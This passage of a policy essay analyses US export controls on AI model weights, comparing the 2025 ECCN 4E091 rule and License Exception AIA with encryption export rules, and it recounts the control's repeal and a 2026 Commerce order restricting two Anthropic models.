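- Under paragraph 18, the company had to vet people with unescorted access and run a program against insider threats. It was to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

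The limit on data leaving the server was stricter for interfaces fast enough to leak the whole model within six months. These could offer only narrow, closely reviewed functions, such as answering queries. At two bytes per weight, the 700-billion-weight model takes up 1.4 terabytes. An interface could leak that much in six months at about 90 kilobytes a second, which is far slower than a home internet connection. Recipients had until January 15, 2026 to meet these conditions, eight months after the rest of the control was due to apply.

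An exception to the deemed-export rule also let companies headquartered in favored countries give permanent regular employees of any nationality access to weights. An American lab would therefore not have needed a license under 4E091 for a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff.

### Weights trained abroad and the warning for cloud providers

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights so that the control would also cover foreign developers, many of whom trained their models on chips made with US technology. The rule depended on the chip controls. Advanced AI chips made abroad, for example in Taiwan, were already subject to the EAR in many cases because the factories used American technology. The new rule extended this reasoning to weights by treating chips and servers as major components of a plant and the weights as the plant's product. If a Brazilian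 lab trained a closed model above the threshold in São Paulo on controlled chips, the model's weights became subject to the EAR.

The lab could still have trained the model and kept it, but it would have needed a license or License Exception AIA to send the weights abroad or to another company in Brazil. Fine-tuning the model on uncontrolled chips or quantizing it (storing the weights less precisely to make the file smaller) would not have removed this requirement.

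Training inside the United States left a different gap. An American cloud company could rent chips to the US subsidiary of a foreign firm and hand over the finished weights in the United States without anything crossing a border, and the subsidiary could then send them to its parent. The bureau responded by adding a red flag, its term for a warning sign that an exporter should investigate before proceeding. A provider that helped train a 4E091 model for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the favored countries was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the warning risked liability for aiding an illegal export.

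### One model, three recipients

Suppose an American company has trained the model with 700 billion weights on 24 trillion tokens, and no open-weight model is good enough to exempt it under Note 2.

The developer could have sent the weights to a German firm under AIA, without waiting or filing a report, once it confirmed that the firm's storage met the three sets of conditions. If the storage fell short, the developer could have applied for a license, with a presumption of approval. It is unclear whether AIA would have covered a German firm with an Indian parent. The preamble rules out AIA when the ultimate parent is outside the favored countries, but the wording of the exception could allow it, because it requires a headquarters *or* a parent in a favored country.

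Poland is in NATO and the European Union but was not on the list, so the developer would have needed a license to send the weights to a Polish firm, and the bureau would have presumed denial. Storing the weights in Frankfurt would not have helped, because the rule depended on where the firm was headquartered. The firm could still have used the model as a hosted service, even from a data center in Warsaw, if an American or other favored company ran the center and met the storage conditions.

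If the developer had published the weights, they would no longer have been subject to 4E091, and anyone, including the German and Polish firms, could have downloaded them without a license or notice to the government. The developer probably could not have given the Polish firm the weights without publishing them. Publication would also have raised the threshold for controlling other companies' closed models if this model was the best open one and matching it took more than 10^26 operations. The bureau had judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks, but at the time it knew of no open model this large.

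### The two regimes compared

| Feature | Encryption rules and License Exception ENC | ECCN 4E091 and License Exception AIA |
|---|---|---|
| Technical threshold | Symmetric keys over 56 bits, with equivalents for public-key systems | 10^26 or more training operations |
| Change over time | Fixed number that nearly all current encryption exceeds | Rises if open-weight models improve enough |
| Published items | Outside the EAR, with an email notice for source code using non-standard ciphers | Outside the entry, with no notice |
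| Mass-market products | Lighter entry, whatever the key length | No equivalent |
| Countries | Most destinations, with shorter waits and fewer limits for allied countries | Companies with headquarters or a parent in favored countries, if located outside Macau and arms-embargoed countries |
| Government buyers | License needed for many sensitive products outside the allied countries | No separate test in the entry or exception |
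| Reports | Yearly product lists or classification requests, and six-monthly sales reports for some products | None for weights |
| Security duties on the recipient | None | Certified storage, limits on data leaving the server, staff vetting |
| Foreign-made items | Covered mainly through American components, code or technology | Covered if trained abroad on controlled chips |

Key length affects how much work an attacker must do, while training operations measure how much work the developer did. Going from 56 to 128 bits multiplies the number of possible keys by 2^72, or about 5 × 10^21, yet any programmer can make the change and it costs the seller almost nothing. Ten times as many training operations need roughly ten times as much computing, and very few companies could have crossed the 4E091 threshold when the bureau wrote it. Only those companies could have known for certain whether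 they had crossed it, because a product's key length is part of its specification but the number of training operations is not visible in a file of weights.

The two thresholds also become outdated in different ways. The 56-bit threshold no longer separates ordinary encryption from strong encryption, so the encryption rules now rely on other features to sort products. More models would have crossed the 10^26 threshold over time, because developers were increasing the scale of their largest models several-fold each year. Better methods would also have let models below the threshold match older ones above it. Note 2 addressed only the first problem, and only if open-weight developers kept up. The bureau would have needed a new rule to lower the threshold.

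The control had no mass-market relief, so a closed model above 10^26 operations would have needed a license or AIA even if the developer sold copies in shops. This would have had a limited effect, because developers of closed models mostly sell access and keep the weights, and the bureau had not restricted access. It would have most affected companies that wanted to install a model on a customer's own servers, for example at a foreign bank that would not send its data outside.

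In exchange for permission to export, ENC mainly requires companies to give the government information, and it sets no rules for how a buyer guards a router. AIA's terms for model weights were almost the opposite. Its certification and reporting requirements did not apply to weights, so the bureau would have had to request an exporter's records to find out where a model had gone. But the recipient had to protect the file to a standard that few private data centers outside government work would have met. This makes sense if the main danger is theft, though it would have left officials with little idea of how many copies existed.

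The two sets of rules differed even more in how they treated foreign buyers. A company in a country outside the allied group can buy most American encryption immediately or after a 30-day wait, but a company outside the favored countries could not have used License Exception AIA at all.

The two exceptions differ partly because of how they came about. By the time ENC appeared in December 1998, officials had reviewed encryption exports case by case for decades, and they widened the exception over the next 22 years as they learned which filings they could do without. The bureau introduced AIA in the same document as the control it relaxed. It issued the framework as an interim final rule, inviting comments after the rule had taken effect, and expected only 800 more submissions from the entire framework, including those for chips. It had no body of past license applications for model weights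 to help it judge which recipients were safe or what security they could afford.

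## From non-enforcement to removal, and the dispute over the encryption precedent, May 2025 to December 2026

ECCN 4E091 never restricted anyone in practice. Two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the listing, then took eighteen months to repeal it. In the meantime, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its Claude models, which went further than anything in the January 2025 rule. The order revived the argument over what the government should have learned from encryption export controls.

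### The slow repeal

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department said in a press release that it would not enforce the January framework, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had told the Bureau of Industry and Security's enforcement officials to disregard it, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The department called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a replacement.

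A press release cannot repeal a regulation, and the department was vague about what it had done. It wrote on its website that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the attached PDF that it had "initiated" one. That November, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and gives Congress 60 days to reject it through a special procedure.

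GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule in its own right. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion, but GAO found that promising not to enforce the requirements against any exporter suspended their licensing duties. GAO also found that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect until Commerce finished repealing it. A developer that sent weights covered by 4E091 abroad without authorization was therefore still breaking the law, and its only protection was a policy that Commerce could reverse.

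The bureau had sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The formal repeal came on November 19, in an interim final rule mainly about advanced chips in foreign data centers. Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau kept both a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The bureau removed 4E091 and will accept comments on the changes until January 19, 2027.

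The control list therefore no longer has an entry specifically for model weights. Closed weights that fit no other entry should now count as EAR99, so most exports of them need no license. This follows from the structure of the list rather than from official guidance, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention weights. Exporters of EAR99 items still need a license for embargoed countries and certain forbidden uses. The bureau can also require one by writing to a company.

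### The order against Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Commerce did that on Friday, June 12, 2026, by sending Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which the bureau uses to tell one named company that a particular export now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the bureau had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, which instead covered every foreign person. Anthropic needed a license to export or transfer Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, or to give any foreign person access to either, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

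Officials acted after another company, reportedly Amazon, warned them of a way around the safeguards that stopped the models from helping hackers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

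Anthropic had no reliable way to tell its users' nationalities. The order also covered foreign students and workers in the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Within hours the company disabled both models for everyone.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted this result and used export law to get it. An official had told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. That purpose has little to do with nationality, which supports Transformer's reading, but an anonymous remark is weak evidence of what Lutnick intended.

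Commerce cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets the bureau require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for that fear, but reports no known precedent for using the provision against foreigners of every country. Commerce did not rely on 4E091, which was still legally in effect but would have been of little use because it did not restrict hosted access.

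On June 26 Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 got no exemption. Commerce withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The withdrawal gave the company what it most needed and made it less likely that a court would decide whether the order was legal.

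### Is using a hosted model an export?

The deemed-export rule applies only to the release of "technology" or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt releases neither. The user sends and receives text without seeing the weights, the architecture or the code. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology.

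Commerce might reply that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The EAR expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct source code from it. Likewise, the possibility of distillation should not turn access to a model into a release. The analogy helps only with foreigners inside the United States, since sending object code abroad is an ordinary export, although a hosted model's users abroad do not receive object code either.

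The bureau's past advice also supports Anthropic's position. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes a series of advisory opinions, beginning in 2009, in which the bureau held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thought the bureau lacked that power, although legislators sometimes pass bills to settle doubt about existing law.

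A more promising theory for the government is that a model's answers can be exports. The EAR's definition of technology covers information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and according to an essay in Just Security, it makes no difference whether a person or an AI produced the information. If a model gave a foreign user the design of a controlled weapon component, that answer could be an export. This would justify controls on particular answers, but Commerce restricted the two models as a whole and did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone make. As Rozenshtein observes, a blanket ban would then require proof that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the fact in dispute.

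The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign engineers, because someone who works directly with the weights probably receives technology. But applying it to them made less practical sense, since Anthropic might have needed some of them to fix the problem. Lutnick's second letter removed this difficulty for Mythos 5, much as the January 2025 rule had with its exception for permanent employees.

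In November the bureau restricted remote access to advanced chips without deciding whether such access is itself an export. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the center will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The export is the shipment of the chips, and the rule does not turn a prompt to an American model into an export. Wiley thinks the rule narrows the old position without overturning it.

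### Copying and secrecy

Critics of model controls often compare them with the encryption rules. EFF did so in June 2026, arguing that the order kept useful software from the public while other developers were already catching up. The Center for Data Innovation makes the same comparison in an article published by CEPA, a Washington think tank, saying that the encryption controls left innocent users abroad less secure and hurt American competitiveness, with little evidence that they worked. PGP is the most vivid example, because after one programmer gave it away, no prosecutor could have recalled the copies.

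The comparison with encryption fits open weights, which also can't be recalled once published, much better than it fits closed weights. Phil Zimmermann could write PGP alone and wanted people to have it. A developer needs thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and its business usually depends on keeping the weights private. Software companies in the 1990s fought for permission to export their encryption products, whereas most closed-model developers don't want to release their weights. A control on closed weights would therefore meet less resistance than the encryption controls did, but it would also add less to the protection companies already provide. Much of its value would come from forcing them to guard against theft better than they otherwise would.

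The size of the file gives little protection. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 5.6 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about twelve and a half hours.

### Foreign availability

That is the size of Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Moonshot published the weights on July 27, so anyone could download, modify and run the model without charge. Scientific American reports that in Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but worse than Fable 5. So six weeks after the June order, a foreign company with enough hardware could have replaced Fable 5 with a somewhat weaker model that no American official could switch off.

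This resembles the market that Lance Hoffman's team surveyed in 1999, except that buyers then lost little by choosing a strong foreign cipher over an American one, while buyers who settled for K3 got a worse model than Fable 5. Controls on the best closed models can therefore still delay foreigners while those models keep their lead. A delay of a few weeks might be useful if the government used it to fix its own systems, as the official quoted by Axios had in mind. It would have been much less useful to the National Security Agency in the 1990s, which wanted to keep reading foreign communications for years.

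The supply of open models also depends on Beijing. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes both Washington and Beijing as preparing to restrict them, with Washington likely to blacklist some Chinese technology companies. CNAS (2026), a think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their best models, possibly by forbidding them to publish the weights. Such limits would weaken the foreign-availability argument for later models, but not for K3, which people outside China have already downloaded.

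Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, takes a middle position, arguing that developers lose control of weights once they publish them but that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. In November, the bureau chose computing power. Chips are a better chokepoint than software because nobody can copy them over the internet, and a lab without enough of them will struggle to train another model like K3. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) goes further and urges policymakers to abandon export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs.

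### Are weights speech?

EFF also argued in June that "code is speech", the principle it had helped to establish in the encryption cases. The Sixth Circuit's holding in *Junger* that the First Amendment protects source code still stands, but people wrote that code and others could read it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, considers this difference crucial because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine.

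Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an essay about a California safety bill, argues that a government does not suppress anybody's message when it restricts weights because of what they can do. Training produces the weights, no human writes them, and leading experts took months to begin interpreting those of a medium-sized model. Even if a court did find some expression in weights, the essay argues, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, under which a restriction must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burden speech no more than that interest requires. The essay acknowledges that some AI laws would violate the First Amendment, such as one forbidding models to criticize the government.

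Another essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that because language models are models of expressive activity, they have a claim to be "pure speech" and to the protection of strict scrutiny, the most demanding test. The essay concedes that this is contestable and that the government could still regulate AI systems.

The skeptics have the better argument about weights. The bureau's old defense, that it controlled software for its function, was unconvincing for source code that programmers could read, but it is much more convincing for weights, which are trillions of numbers that nobody can read. Hosted access is a harder case for the government because users write prompts and read the answers. The joint essay itself concedes that tools for expression get some protection, though less than speech does.

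Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but proposes that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections regardless. Such protections might address the objections about discretion and procedure that Judge Betty Fletcher raised in her withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion. The same objections could apply to a confidential letter that took effect at once and set no public standard for getting a license. License Exception ENC does better on both counts because its criteria are published and most exporters can go ahead after a 30-day wait.

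### Defensive and offensive uses

Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and in the 1990s its use abroad meant the government could read less of what foreigners wrote. The fear about Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was that foreigners would use the models to find unknown software flaws, write programs to exploit those flaws, and attack American systems. This gives officials a stronger reason to restrict the models than they had to restrict encryption.

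Defenders also need this skill, because they have to find flaws to fix them. EFF cites an open letter in which security experts and executives warned that the June order kept the best tools from defenders while attackers would soon have tools almost as good. Truth on the Market makes a related case for keeping both open and proprietary models available, so that defensive tools can spread widely. Commerce accepted part of the argument when it restored access to Mythos 5 for selected infrastructure operators. But a list of approved American defenders still leaves out foreign companies and volunteers who maintain software that Americans use. In 2015, the FREAK flaw had shown that a restriction aimed at foreigners could leave even the NSA's website vulnerable.

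The strength of the defensive case depends on whether attackers or defenders act faster. An attacker can exploit a flaw as soon as a model finds it, but a defender has to write a fix, test it and get users to install it. A developer that hosts its model has some influence over who is faster, because it can refuse dangerous requests, monitor for abuse, close accounts and give trusted defenders access first. A company that sold an encryption program in 1999 could do none of this after the sale. These measures are of limited use if users can get around the safeguards, and a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot apply them to copies run by others.

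### Proposals for a new system

There appears to be no current proposal for an ENC-style exception for models, with duties that vary by product and buyer, though some elements of one have been proposed separately. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could list models with specified technical features under 0Y521, a holding category for items without a permanent entry, so that every developer would know what concerns the government. Just Security's essay on Chinese models proposes requiring developers to pass safety tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before they can sell any model in the United States, wherever it was made.

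The closest existing arrangement to ENC is voluntary. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump set up a system for AI companies to cooperate with the government on new models. According to EFF, companies are encouraged to submit models for cybersecurity testing 30 days before release. Like a classification request under ENC, this lets officials examine a product before most customers get it. ENC also specifies when the exporter's wait ends and what it may then ship. By contrast, in late June one developer that had limited its new models to a small group at the government's request was still working with officials on a "repeatable process" for later releases.
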